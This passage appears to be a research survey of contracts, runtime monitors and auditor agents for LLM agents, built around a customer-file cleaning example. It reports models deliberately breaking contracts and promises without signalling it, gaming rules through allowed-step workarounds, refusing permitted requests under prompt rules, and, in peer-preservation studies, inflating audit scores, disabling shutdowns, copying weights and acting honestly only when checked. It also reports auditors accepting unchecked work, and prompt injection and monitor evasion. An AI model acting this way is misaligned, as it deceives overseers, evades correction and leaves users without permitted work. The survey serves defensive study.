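With the simpler records, the average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9. This is puzzling because a higher chance should encourage cooperation. Some of the fall may come from the scoring, which gives early rounds more weight when further rounds are less likely.

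### Perfect enforcement

The main limit of both studies is that their software enforces every contract perfectly. It sees who took each action and adjusts the scores, so no agent can hide a move, dispute a verdict or leave without paying. The experiments therefore don't test contracts under unreliable enforcement. In the earlier example of two agents cleaning each other's files, a fine of 1.5 deterred selling only if the enforcer collected it more than two-thirds of the time.

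The CoopEval games also required no interpretation. Players chose between actions with labels such as A0 and A1, and the rules gave the payoff for every combination. Nobody had to decide whether a file was clean enough or find out who had leaked it. The score of 0.80 shows that language models can often agree on useful terms when enforcement is free and certain, but it probably overstates how well contracts would work for the cleaning job.

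### Promises that agents can break

Other experiments let agents break their promises. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a small board of red and blue squares. The agents paid for their moves with coloured chips, but one had no blue chips and the other had no red ones, so they often needed each other's help. An agent could promise to pay for its partner's later moves, but nothing forced it to keep the promise. On average, the six models failed to keep 32% of these promises when they came due. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. Some of the failures may have been mistakes, since an agent could run out of the chips it had promised.

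The researchers then tried three kinds of contract. The first was a short program that moved the chips automatically. The second was the agents' negotiation in plain language, which a judge model read at every turn to decide whether the contract covered a move. The third transferred points instead of chips between the agents when one of them reached its goal. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached their goals in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the program and 46% with the plain-language contract.

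Wyse and colleagues found the judge highly accurate, so it was not the main problem. The plain-language contracts also covered about as many moves as the programs did, usually slightly too few for both players to finish. Agents with the program made further deals to cover the rest. Agents with the plain-language contract proposed only about half as many deals, and when they refused an offer, they nearly always said their contract already gave them what they needed. A contract can evidently do harm by making an agent overconfident. However, each model played only against a copy of itself, and the models were fairly old.

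### Contracts that nobody enforces

*ContractSim*, the simulation in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, is closer to ordinary business. A customer and a caterer agree on meals, prices and payment dates, then carry out the contract over eleven weeks, alternating between payments and deliveries. Ingredients can spoil, change in price or fail to arrive. No court or software punishes a breach. The paper tests Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, all released in 2026.

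In one experiment, the models were given 180 ready-made contracts, so that keeping a contract could be tested separately from negotiating one. The other party was a program that kept its side until the model broke the agreement. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the food. In one example, Claude Opus 5, as a supplier, delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then deliberately stopped.

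Bad luck explains few of these breaches. When a program that tried to comply played the supplier, it failed in only 2.8% of games, and the models breached about as often when the contracts were easy to fulfil. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' were deliberate.

The researchers had told the models only to maximise their own gain, so the results do not show that models break contracts regardless of their instructions. When the researchers told the models not to be the first to break a contract, or described incentives such as future dealings, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models also earned less, and as suppliers they did considerably worse than the program that tried to comply. This gives owners a reason to leave such instructions out, and a retailer normally cannot see what instructions a stranger's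 agent has.

Escrow would prevent GPT-5.6 Sol's most common breach, because the customer would have to deposit the money before deliveries began. It would not prevent an agent from leaking a file. Both parties in *ContractSim* can see every payment and delivery, so it is clear who broke the contract even without enforcement. The experiment removes enforcement entirely, so it does not show what happens when a judge catches some breaches, misses others and occasionally rules against an honest agent.

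### Breaches without stated intent, and penalties without effect

An agent's reasoning may give little warning of a breach. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models that it had publicly announced a move in a game, then asked what it would do. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. They took 73% of the opportunities to gain without hurting the group, but only 38% of those to gain at its expense. In most cases, they did not acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

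A monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for an intention to cheat could therefore miss many breaches. But the researchers assigned the promises, and a model may take a promise more seriously if it chose the promise itself. They also asked for only brief reasoning, which may explain some of the cases where the reasoning didn't mention an intention to cheat.

Penalties also fail if the agent does not respond to them. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), an experiment with a simulated society, an agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Across all the agents, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor could read its sanctions, but the researchers had given it a profile that called for creating conflict. In its reasoning, it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as something to avoid.

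One agent with such an unusual profile cannot show how common this is, but it does show that calculations of fines and stakes rest on the assumption that someone who controls the agent's behaviour minds the loss. An owner who loses a deposit might rewrite the profile, but until then the agent continues as before. *Guardrails Between Agents* concludes that technical controls on the agent's actions have to take over where sanctions fail.

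## Benchmark tests of runtime constraints

A runtime constraint applies to an action before it takes effect, whereas a sanction comes too late to help the victim, even if the agent learns from it. Researchers test runtime constraints mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring.

### How a monitor fits into the agent's loop

Suppose the cleaning agent has read the customer file and is about to look up a postcode on a public website. The model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The call has no effect until the surrounding software runs the tool, so the monitor checks it before then. The monitor compares the call with its rules and a record of the agent's actions so far, then allows it, changes it, blocks it or refers it to a person for a decision. If the monitor blocks the call, it normally sends the model the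 reason.

The owner could instead write the rule in the agent's prompt. The model would then have to remember the rule, apply it correctly and follow it even when a comment field contains conflicting instructions.

Xiao and colleagues compared these two approaches with a third, in which another language model judges every call. They used SOPBench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent, for example at a bank or a library, has to follow a written procedure that permits some requests and forbids others. The table gives averages over seven domains with 40 tasks each.

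| How the rules were applied | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Another model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Monitor | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

Rules in the prompt prevented most forbidden actions, but they also made the agent refuse many requests it should have carried out. This problem grew with the number of rules, and the agent completed 87% of permitted requests on the tasks with the fewest rules but only 18% on those with ten or more. The prompt was also less effective with a weaker model, blocking 45% of forbidden requests instead of 94%, while the monitor still blocked 98%.

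The monitor caused few false blocks. When the researchers replayed recorded runs of 23 models, it wrongly flagged less than 1% of the safe runs for 19 of them, and 4.5% for the model with the highest rate. But the benchmark suited the monitor well, because each procedure came with a formal list of conditions that Xiao and colleagues could turn into rules almost directly, and the tasks tested those same conditions. A retailer rarely states its wishes about its customer file so formally.

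### Triggers, conditions and responses: AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for writing such rules. In their own example, an agent that is about to transfer money must ask its user first unless the recipient is a family member. A rule for the cleaning job could look like this:

```
rule @keep_customer_file_private
trigger
    before_action
check
    customer_file_read
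    sends_data_out
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here any action the agent is about to take. The rule applies only if both conditions under "check" are true. Someone has to write a short program for each condition, and the one for `sends_data_out` has to cover every channel through which data can leave. This rule pauses the agent and asks a person. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action such as looking up the postcode in a local copy, or have the model reconsider. Reconsidering is the least predictable response because a language model again makes the decision.

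Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 harmful instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The rate was 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been asked to write. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. Automatic blocking would therefore have wrongly stopped about one in six of the flagged programs. The test contained no ordinary programming tasks, so it does not show how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

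The household robot test measured both safety and the completion of safe tasks. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%. In the last test, six rules kept a simulated self-driving car within the law in all eight scenarios.

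Checking the conditions took less than three milliseconds on average, while a coding task took about 25 seconds. The checking time excludes how long a person takes to respond when a rule requires inspection. A retailer whose staff had to approve every flagged action might wait much longer for their replies than for the agent to do its work.

The tests were also repetitive, which helped the results. A single rule about pouring covered 96 of the 250 hazards in the robot test, and Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. In the coding test, the harmful instruction came from the user, but in an open network, an owner who wants the agent to do harm can remove the monitor.

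### Contracts that allow for recovery

An AgentSpec rule treats every violation alike. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) instead proposes contracts that allow some violations if the agent recovers, arguing that perfect compliance is too strict a standard for language models, whose output varies from run to run.

Such a contract has four kinds of terms. Preconditions must hold before the agent starts. Invariants describe what must remain true throughout, and governance policies limit the agent's actions. Both can be hard, so that one violation breaches the contract, or soft, so that the agent may correct itself. Recovery mechanisms set out what happens after a soft violation, such as prompting the agent again. In outline, a contract for the cleaning job might be:

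```
preconditions:
  - the agent is running on the agreed machine
invariants:
  soft:
    - at most 2% of addresses are invalid
      recovery: ask the agent to check them again
governance:
  hard:
    - sent_data_after_read equals false
satisfaction:
  p: 0.99    delta: 0.1    k: 3
```

The monitor relies on other software to inspect the agent's behavior and supply values such as `sent_data_after_read`, so the contract is only as reliable as that software.

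The last line sets the standard of compliance, which Bhardwaj calls (p, δ, k)-satisfaction. Let H(t) be the share of hard constraints that hold at step t of a session with T steps, and S(t) the share of soft ones. If the preconditions hold, the agent satisfies the contract when both of these are true:

Pr[H(t) = 1 at every step t] ≥ p

Pr[whenever S(t) < 1 − δ, S returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps] ≥ p

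With the values above, the agent must get through at least 99% of its sessions without breaking a hard constraint. In at least 99% of sessions, it must also recover within three steps whenever it meets fewer than 90% of the soft constraints. This standard is sensible for tone or formatting, but applied to confidentiality, it allows an agent to leak one customer file in every hundred jobs and still satisfy its contract.

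Bhardwaj also calculates how much recovery can help. Suppose an agent complies at each step with probability q, independently of the other steps, and recovers from a violation with probability r. It commits no violation in T steps with probability qᵀ, and it leaves none uncorrected with probability at least

1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r).

If an agent complies at each step with probability q = 0.99, it has a 37% chance of completing T = 100 steps without a violation. If it also recovers from 95% of its violations (r = 0.95), it has at least a 95% chance of leaving none uncorrected. No one can recover a leaked file, so r is 0 for the confidentiality clause, and the agent's chance of finishing the session without an uncorrected violation is still 37%.

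Guarantees also weaken along a chain of agents. Suppose five agents each satisfy their contracts with probability 0.95 and each of the four handovers between them works with probability 0.98. If the failures are independent, the whole chain works about 71% of the time. Such chains can form in an open network, where the cleaning agent may hire other agents, which may hire others in turn.

### The bound on drift

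Long sessions can also lead an agent gradually away from its instructions. Bhardwaj calls this drift and measures it as D, the distance between the agent's recent mix of actions and the mix in sessions where it behaved well. The model of drift is

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW,

where α is the rate at which the agent drifts without correction, γ is the strength of the correction and the last term is random noise. The correction grows with D, so on average drift settles at α/γ. If α is 0.02 and γ is 0.2, for example, it settles at 0.1.

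This bound applies to an average, so it is less useful for rare but serious breaches. For example, one email with the customer file attached hardly changes the agent's overall mix of actions.

The experiments support the theory only weakly. In 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2's drift score, which also counts broken constraints, stayed near 0.083 for the first eight turns, then rose to 0.169 by the last. The sessions were too short to show where it would settle. In another experiment, Bhardwaj removed the recovery mechanism. In theory this should weaken the correction and increase drift, but the average drift of all four models stayed the same to three decimal places.

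In the main experiment, seven models acted as financial advisers, each in 30 sessions with a contract and 30 without. They met 97.3% of the hard constraints with a contract and 96.1% without. Nearly all of this small gain came from Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, since the other models complied almost perfectly even without one.

The evaluator found an average of 6.15 soft-constraint violations per session with a contract and only 0.10 without. Bhardwaj concludes that contracts make hidden violations visible. That explanation is hard to accept because the same evaluator also checked the sessions without a contract. Agents with a contract may really have broken more soft constraints, or the evaluator may have treated the two sets of sessions differently.

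The contracts also triggered another safeguard, the content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform, where the models ran. The filter reacted to words in the contracts such as "prohibited" and blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate sessions, so Bhardwaj had to use a less restrictive filter and soften the wording. Combining safeguards can therefore cause many false blocks even when each one works well on its own.

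### Checking the plan before acting: Soteria

Blocking an action can leave an agent stuck. If the cleaning agent reads the customer file before it has downloaded the postcodes, the monitor blocks the download, and the agent cannot undo the read. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a plan, which software checks before the agent uses any tool.

The rules are logical formulas about the order and content of tool calls. The confidentiality rule for the cleaning job would be

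∀ c : Read-File. ∀ c′ : Send-Out. ¬(c ≺ c′),

where c ≺ c′ means that c happens before c′. In words, the agent may not send anything out after any reading of the file. A rule can also require a value to come from a particular tool. The fingerprint in the agent's delivery record, for instance, would have to come from the tool that calculated it, so the model could not make one up.

A plan consists of steps joined by tool calls, with conditions that determine which branch to follow. Dafny, a program-checking tool, then tries to prove that each call meets its tool's requirements, that the agent cannot get stuck, and that every route through the plan obeys the rules. A plan that reads the file before downloading the postcodes fails this check. The planner receives an explanation and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes in full, the agent uses the one that comes closest.

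The model may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each call during the job. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find another way to proceed. The plan can also include later duties that a monitor alone cannot enforce, such as deleting the working copy after delivery.

He et al. compared Soteria with other safeguards on 207 tasks, using four models. The tasks covered airline and retail customer service, along with selected tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark that involved files, documents and terminal commands. The table gives the airline and Toolathlon results for Claude Opus 4.6. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each action, and ABC is Bhardwaj's system.

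| Safeguard | Airline tasks completed | Completed without a violation | Cost per task | Toolathlon tasks completed | Completed without a violation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 52% | $0.32 | 30% | 12% | $0.97 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 70% | 54% | $0.33 | 21% | 9% | $0.90 |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 56% | $0.34 | 28% | 9% | $0.93 |
| ABC | 56% | 50% | $0.33 | 21% | 5% | $0.98 |
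| Soteria | 88% | 88% | $0.80 | 19% | 19% | $0.43 |

With Soteria, the agent committed no violations on any task with any model. Soteria also helped the agent finish more work on the airline tasks, but it more than doubled the cost because the agent makes a new plan each time the customer replies. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and they cost less with Soteria than without a safeguard. The agent completed fewer Toolathlon tasks overall with Soteria, but it completed more of them properly.

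He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforced, so a working monitor was bound to have zero violations. They also corrected some rules and added others while reviewing the results. The other safeguards used translations of rules designed for Soteria, and some rules may not have translated well. Not every violation is harmful. In Toolathlon, for example, an agent breaks a rule if it writes a file without reading it back.

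The gain in completed work is also less certain for weaker models. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time. With GPT-5.4-mini, an unchecked plan kept 74% of the airline tasks free of violations. Checking the plan raised this to 80%, and adding the monitor raised it to 100%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 54%, 56% and 100%. Plans gave the agents some guidance, but the monitor prevented most of the violations.

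Formal rules can miss workarounds, as one of the paper's examples shows. An unguarded agent wanted to cancel a reservation that did not qualify for cancellation, so it upgraded the reservation to business class, which did qualify, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave it full marks. Soteria would have made the agent confirm that none of the flights had been flown, but it might not have stopped the workaround, because its rules allow the cancellation of business-class reservations. A misaligned cleaning agent could similarly look for steps that are each allowed but together defeat the purpose of a rule.

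### Limits drawn from the request or the budget

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a new contract from each request, mainly to protect against hijacking, whereas rules written in advance have to suit every job an agent might take. Its software writes the contract before the agent reads any outside material. The contract lists what the agent may change, what it must complete, where it may find missing details and how to confirm that the work is done.

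Suppose the retailer asks the agent to clean the file and save it in the current month's folder. The request doesn't give the folder's name, so the agent may look it up and fill in that blank in the contract. An instruction in a comment field to email the file elsewhere has no effect, because the contract doesn't permit sending email and nothing the agent reads can add to the contract.

Liao and colleagues tested TraceGrant on 949 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, web pages and similar material, and on 400 attacks from another benchmark. None of the attacks succeeded. While under attack, the agent still completed 77% of its tasks on AgentDojo and 83% on the other benchmark.

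TraceGrant does not prevent the agent from including confidential information, such as customer data, in a permitted message. It also treats the user's request as trustworthy, but in an open network the request may come from another agent that has already been hijacked.

Xiao and colleagues also used AgentDojo, but replayed recorded attacks on 22 models instead of running the agents again. Their monitor treats any address or account that first appears in a tool's output as untrusted, and blocks actions directed at it unless the task requires them. The monitor cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked actions in 0.8% of cases. Most of the attacks it missed involved no harmful tool call that it could block. Some only changed what the agent told its user.

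Ye and Tan propose contracts that limit the resources an agent may use. Bhardwaj describes these contracts as a complement to rules about behaviour. The limits on tokens, time and money also apply to subcontractors, so a cleaning agent with a budget of 100 that passes 40 to another agent has 60 left for itself. A budget could have cut short the eleven-day loop that cost $47,000, but it would do little to prevent a leak, because copying a customer file uses almost no resources.

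### Protection and completed work

A safeguard's protection means little without a count of the tasks the agent still completes, because an agent that refuses every task causes no harm. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a classifier that looks for injected instructions cut the attack success rate from 48% to 8%, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73% to 42%. With the monitor that Xiao and colleagues built, slightly more attacks succeeded (11%), but the agent still completed 72% of ordinary tasks, so most retailers would probably prefer it to the classifier.

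Whether a loss of work is acceptable depends on how common and how severe the harm is. Suppose one cleaning job in 1,000 would lead to a leak, and a safeguard prevents every leak. If the safeguard reduces completed jobs by 4.4 percentage points, as AgentSpec did with the household robot, about 44 more jobs go unfinished for each leak prevented. The safeguard is worth having if a leak does more damage than 44 unfinished jobs, which is quite plausible for a file of customer records. The figure would be 10 jobs with the monitor in the SOPBench test, which reduced completed jobs by one percentage point, and 670 with a language model judging every call.

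The loss also depends on what happens after a block. In the healthcare part of SOPBench, completed requests fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after a block, even though it was told the reason and was free to retry. Soteria's plan gives the agent a specific alternative, which may be why agents with Soteria completed more airline tasks than agents without a safeguard. Some agents also give up when nothing blocks them. In the retail tests without a safeguard, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change.

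### Who writes the rules

Most of these systems rely on experts to write or at least check the rules. He and colleagues needed a few hours for each benchmark. A language model drafted the rules from the policy documents, and the researchers compared them with the policy clause by clause. This produced 24 rules for the airline, 33 for the retailer and 41 for Toolathlon. That effort makes sense for an airline that will reuse the rules thousands of times, but much less sense for a retailer that needs one file cleaned.

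Language models could reduce the work of writing rules, but the rules they draft can be too narrow or too broad. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from descriptions and examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code. They missed some of the rest because they fitted the examples too closely, for instance by covering only the sensitive files named there and not similar ones. For the household robot, o1 turned a vague instruction about dangerous pouring into a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering plants. For the car, it applied a bad-weather speed limit only to the fast lane.

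The paper reports a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0% for the robot rules. By the usual definitions, nearly all the actions the rules stopped were hazardous, but the rules missed about three in ten hazards. Elsewhere, the paper gives 95.6% as the share of hazards stopped, so the true miss rate is unclear.

Software can catch some drafting errors. Xiao and colleagues translate each rule back into ordinary language for a person to review, and they test whether all the rules can hold at once. The test would expose the conflict between the confidentiality rule and the duty to send a delivery record, but it would not reveal that someone had forgotten to mention file names as a way to carry data out.

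In each of these tests, a single research team chose the rules, or the software that wrote them, and ran the monitor. Two strangers on an open network first have to agree on whose rules apply and who runs the monitor.

### Opponents who adapt

A fixed benchmark tests a safeguard against attacks chosen in advance. A real attacker can study the safeguard and choose attacks likely to defeat it, so scores on fixed benchmarks usually overstate protection against malicious conduct.

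Tuning adds to the problem, because developers who keep adjusting their rules after looking at failures on a benchmark get better scores without necessarily making their agents safer against new attacks. Xiao and colleagues built one set of AgentDojo rules without using the attacks and another from records of the attacks. With GPT-4o, 11.1% of attacks succeeded under the first set and 0.8% under the second. The researchers present the lower figure only as a diagnostic, since they tested the second set on the same attacks they had used to build it.

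Averages can also mislead, because an opponent does not choose attacks at random. None of the 949 attacks in the TraceGrant test succeeded, which would put the true success rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, if future attacks were random draws from the same source. In AgentSpec's coding test, the rules flagged nearly every attempt in most categories but only 3 of 25 in one. Some of those programs may have been harmless, but an opponent who found a real gap of this kind would keep using it, and the average over all categories would then mean very little.

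An opponent can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 66%. In an open network, the opponent could make each attempt under a new identity.

Tests are more informative when attackers know the rules and can adapt to them. Liao and colleagues limit their claim of no successful attacks to "fixed benchmark settings", and they separately ran attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. Rules that limit actions probably hold up better in such tests than software that looks for suspicious text, because rewording an attack cannot open a connection that the machine does not have. The attacker then has to exploit something the rules permit, such as the delivery record that the cleaning agent must send. The retailer can make this harder by permitting only a few kinds of message and fixing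 their format in advance.

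## Experiments on agents that audit other agents

Agents that audit the cleaning agent may overlook a leak, notice it but not report it, or all make the same mistake. Researchers have tested for all three, mostly in simulated companies and small groups of agents.

### Small auditors that read signed records

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, combines a tamper-evident log with small auditing models. Before the job, the operator writes down the agent's goal, the actions it must not take and the actions that need extra checks. Each time the agent uses a tool, trusted software adds a signed receipt to the log:

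R = (id, tool, H(inputs), H(result), t, σ)

H is a hash function, t is the time and σ is the signature. The agent cannot forge a receipt because only the trusted software holds the signing key.

Several auditors read the log while the agent works. One applies written rules, such as a list of forbidden tools. Another is a classifier trained on examples of aligned and misaligned behaviour, and a third compares the agent's explanations with its goal. If their combined score falls below a threshold, the agent has to justify its action, and the software can pause the agent or take away its tools. In the cleaning job, a receipt would show that the agent sent an email but contain only a hash of the message, so the auditors would also need the message to check whether it held customer data.

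Across 150 test episodes, the system took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a misaligned action, compared with 21.8 seconds for a simpler log monitor. Detection took 9.8 seconds longer without the auditors and 13.4 seconds longer without the receipts, so the receipts seem to matter at least as much as the auditor models that read them.

Gupta does not report what share of misaligned actions the auditors caught. A system that found only one leak in ten could have the same average detection time. Some of the figures also conflict. The false alarm rate is under 7% in the text but 9% in the results table, and the text reports a 12.4% cut in detection time where the table implies 45%. The experiment shows that the parts can work together, but not how reliable they are.

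### Finding the malicious agent in a group

Other experiments count how many malicious agents a system finds. *DART* (2026) tests a reputation system on 19 honest agents and three malicious ones. The malicious agents built up good reputations by behaving well until round 30. The system isolated all three and accused no honest agent.

These samples are small. With 19 honest agents and no false accusations, the actual rate of false accusations could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. With three malicious agents, the actual detection rate could be as low as 37%. The researchers also programmed the attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker might change its behaviour to avoid detection.

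*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) introduces a detector called AcMAS, which reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. AcMAS flags an agent whose activations differ too much from those of normal agents, then adjusts the flagged agent's activations instead of excluding it. Groups protected by AcMAS completed 97% of their tasks, compared with 83% for groups protected by methods that isolate suspects.

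In groups of 8 to 80 agents, AcMAS had an F1 score of 0.92 to 0.97. F1 combines the share of malicious agents that a detector catches with the share of its accusations that are correct. The share of correct accusations depends heavily on how many agents are malicious, which was up to 40% in these tests. A detector that catches 95% of malicious agents and wrongly accuses 2% of honest ones would be right in about 97% of its accusations if 40% of agents were malicious, but in only about 32% if 1% were. Penalties based on its accusations would then fall mostly on honest agents.

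An agent may correctly accuse another of a fault without knowing what caused it. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) groups agents that make honest errors with agents that deceive, because reliable agents cannot tell them apart. Either way, the retailer would have good reason to stop using the accused agent.

### Auditors that protect the agents they inspect

An auditor that notices a fault may not report it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that would lead to another agent's shutdown if done faithfully. They didn't tell the models to protect the other agent, only that the models had dealt with it before and whether it had been cooperative. They first tested seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The ICML version adds Claude Opus 4.5.

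*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes the six scenarios, all set at a fictional company called OpenBrain. Two were audits. In one, the model graded a peer's financial results from A to C. The peer's losses called for a C, which meant shutdown. In the other, the model marked 20 of the peer's answers, and the peer would be shut down if its average fell below a threshold. A third scenario also let the model edit the file that controlled shutdowns. A fourth compared models that expected the company to review their decisions with models that expected no review. In the last two, the model had to move or delete files on a server that held the peer's weights.

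The researchers measured score inflation as the share of runs in which the model raised a failing peer above the threshold, minus the same share in runs that never mentioned shutdown. For example, a model that passed the peer in 60% of runs with the threat and 20% without it would have an inflation rate of 40 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of ordinary marking errors and general leniency.

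All the models protected their peers in some way. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. These rates measure tampering and copying, so they are weak evidence of how often an auditor would file a false report. Score inflation was less uniform. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) describes GPT-5.2's inflation as consistent but moderate, while Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct.

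Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, refused tasks that would shut down its peer and openly called them unethical. A refusal is inconvenient for the retailer, but the retailer can appoint another auditor. A false pass is worse because it gives the retailer no reason to check again. Some models also scored honestly when they expected people to check their work and inflated scores when they expected no check, so announced spot checks could make auditors look more honest than they are.

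A replication posted on LessWrong, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models. Protection again tended to be stronger for more cooperative peers, but the size of the effect was less consistent. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash, perhaps because Google had updated the model. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Any single percentage from these studies is therefore a poor predictor of how another auditor will behave.

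### Why models protect their peers

Potter and colleagues do not know the cause. Kahn lists several possibilities from their paper: the models may be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data, applying safety training about harm too broadly, or showing a real preference for keeping other models running.

When the replication's researchers replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, the four models they tested protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI. This is some evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. It is consistent with a general reluctance to cause harm, but doesn't prove that explanation.

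Ordinary caution may explain some of the copying. In the original file-deletion task, the company never said it no longer needed the weights. In one run of the follow-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a way to "backup the critical model weights" before clearing the disk, as a careful administrator might. The follow-up therefore includes one version where the company says it no longer needs the files and another that replaces the weights with a customer database. Caution about deletion is a weaker explanation for the inflated scores, because an agent giving scores has no file to save.

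Critics of earlier shutdown experiments attributed the models' behavior to the prompts. Kahn reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found almost no scheming for self-preservation once they removed language that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to the cleaning job. An agent that gets a bad audit there loses its stake but is not shut down, and strangers have no long history of cooperation. However, the models gave some protection even to peers that had treated them badly. Dietrich suggests hiding the names of the models from the auditor, but has not tested this. Since the models also protected people, hiding the penalty may be more useful. The inflation rate measures the effect of mentioning shutdown, so an auditor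 that does not know the consequences of a low score has less reason to inflate it.

Reading the auditor's reasoning might also help. Kimi K2.5 acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification in 99% of the cases where it protected a peer. The promise-breaking models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* usually gave no such sign.

### Auditors that stop asking for evidence

Auditors may also approve work they have not checked. In a game from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), by Shi, Zhang and Yang, two agents repeatedly check each other's work. An agent is allowed to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the log is always too long to send through the channel between them. Agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches the true quality of the work. Since the work is usually good, accepting it based on a summary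 usually earns the points. In 94% of runs across ten models, both agents accepted work this way at least once.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) saved 45 of these pairs after both agents had twice accepted work without the log, then resumed them under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted work without the log.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
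|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Notice that rewards had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with a message naming the breach | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stopped and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The habit continued after the reward that had produced it ended. The penalty had little effect on its own, but it was barely large enough, because it only cancelled the 10 points for correctly accepting good work. A larger penalty might have worked better. The message made a clear difference with GPT-6-Luna, so an auditor may need to be told what it did wrong before a penalty can change its behavior.

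The most reliable remedy was to let complete logs through, which made the rule possible to follow. Agents that had been accepting summaries then wrongly accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. "Collusion" may be a harsh word for agents given a rule they could not follow, and Cahyono treats the start of the behaviour as a reasonable adaptation. If the retailer's contract requires auditors to read a trace, it must also give them a way to receive all of it.

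Training can also help. *PROVE* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach agents to base their verdicts on verified evidence. Acceptance without the log fell from 72.5% to 5.5%, and wrong acceptances fell from 9.8% to 4.0% of all verdicts. The agents did their own tasks about as well as before. In an open network, however, the retailer normally can't tell whether a stranger's auditor has had such training.

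### How much extra auditors add

Additional auditors help less the more their errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this overlap among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as

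k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli measured ρ at 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

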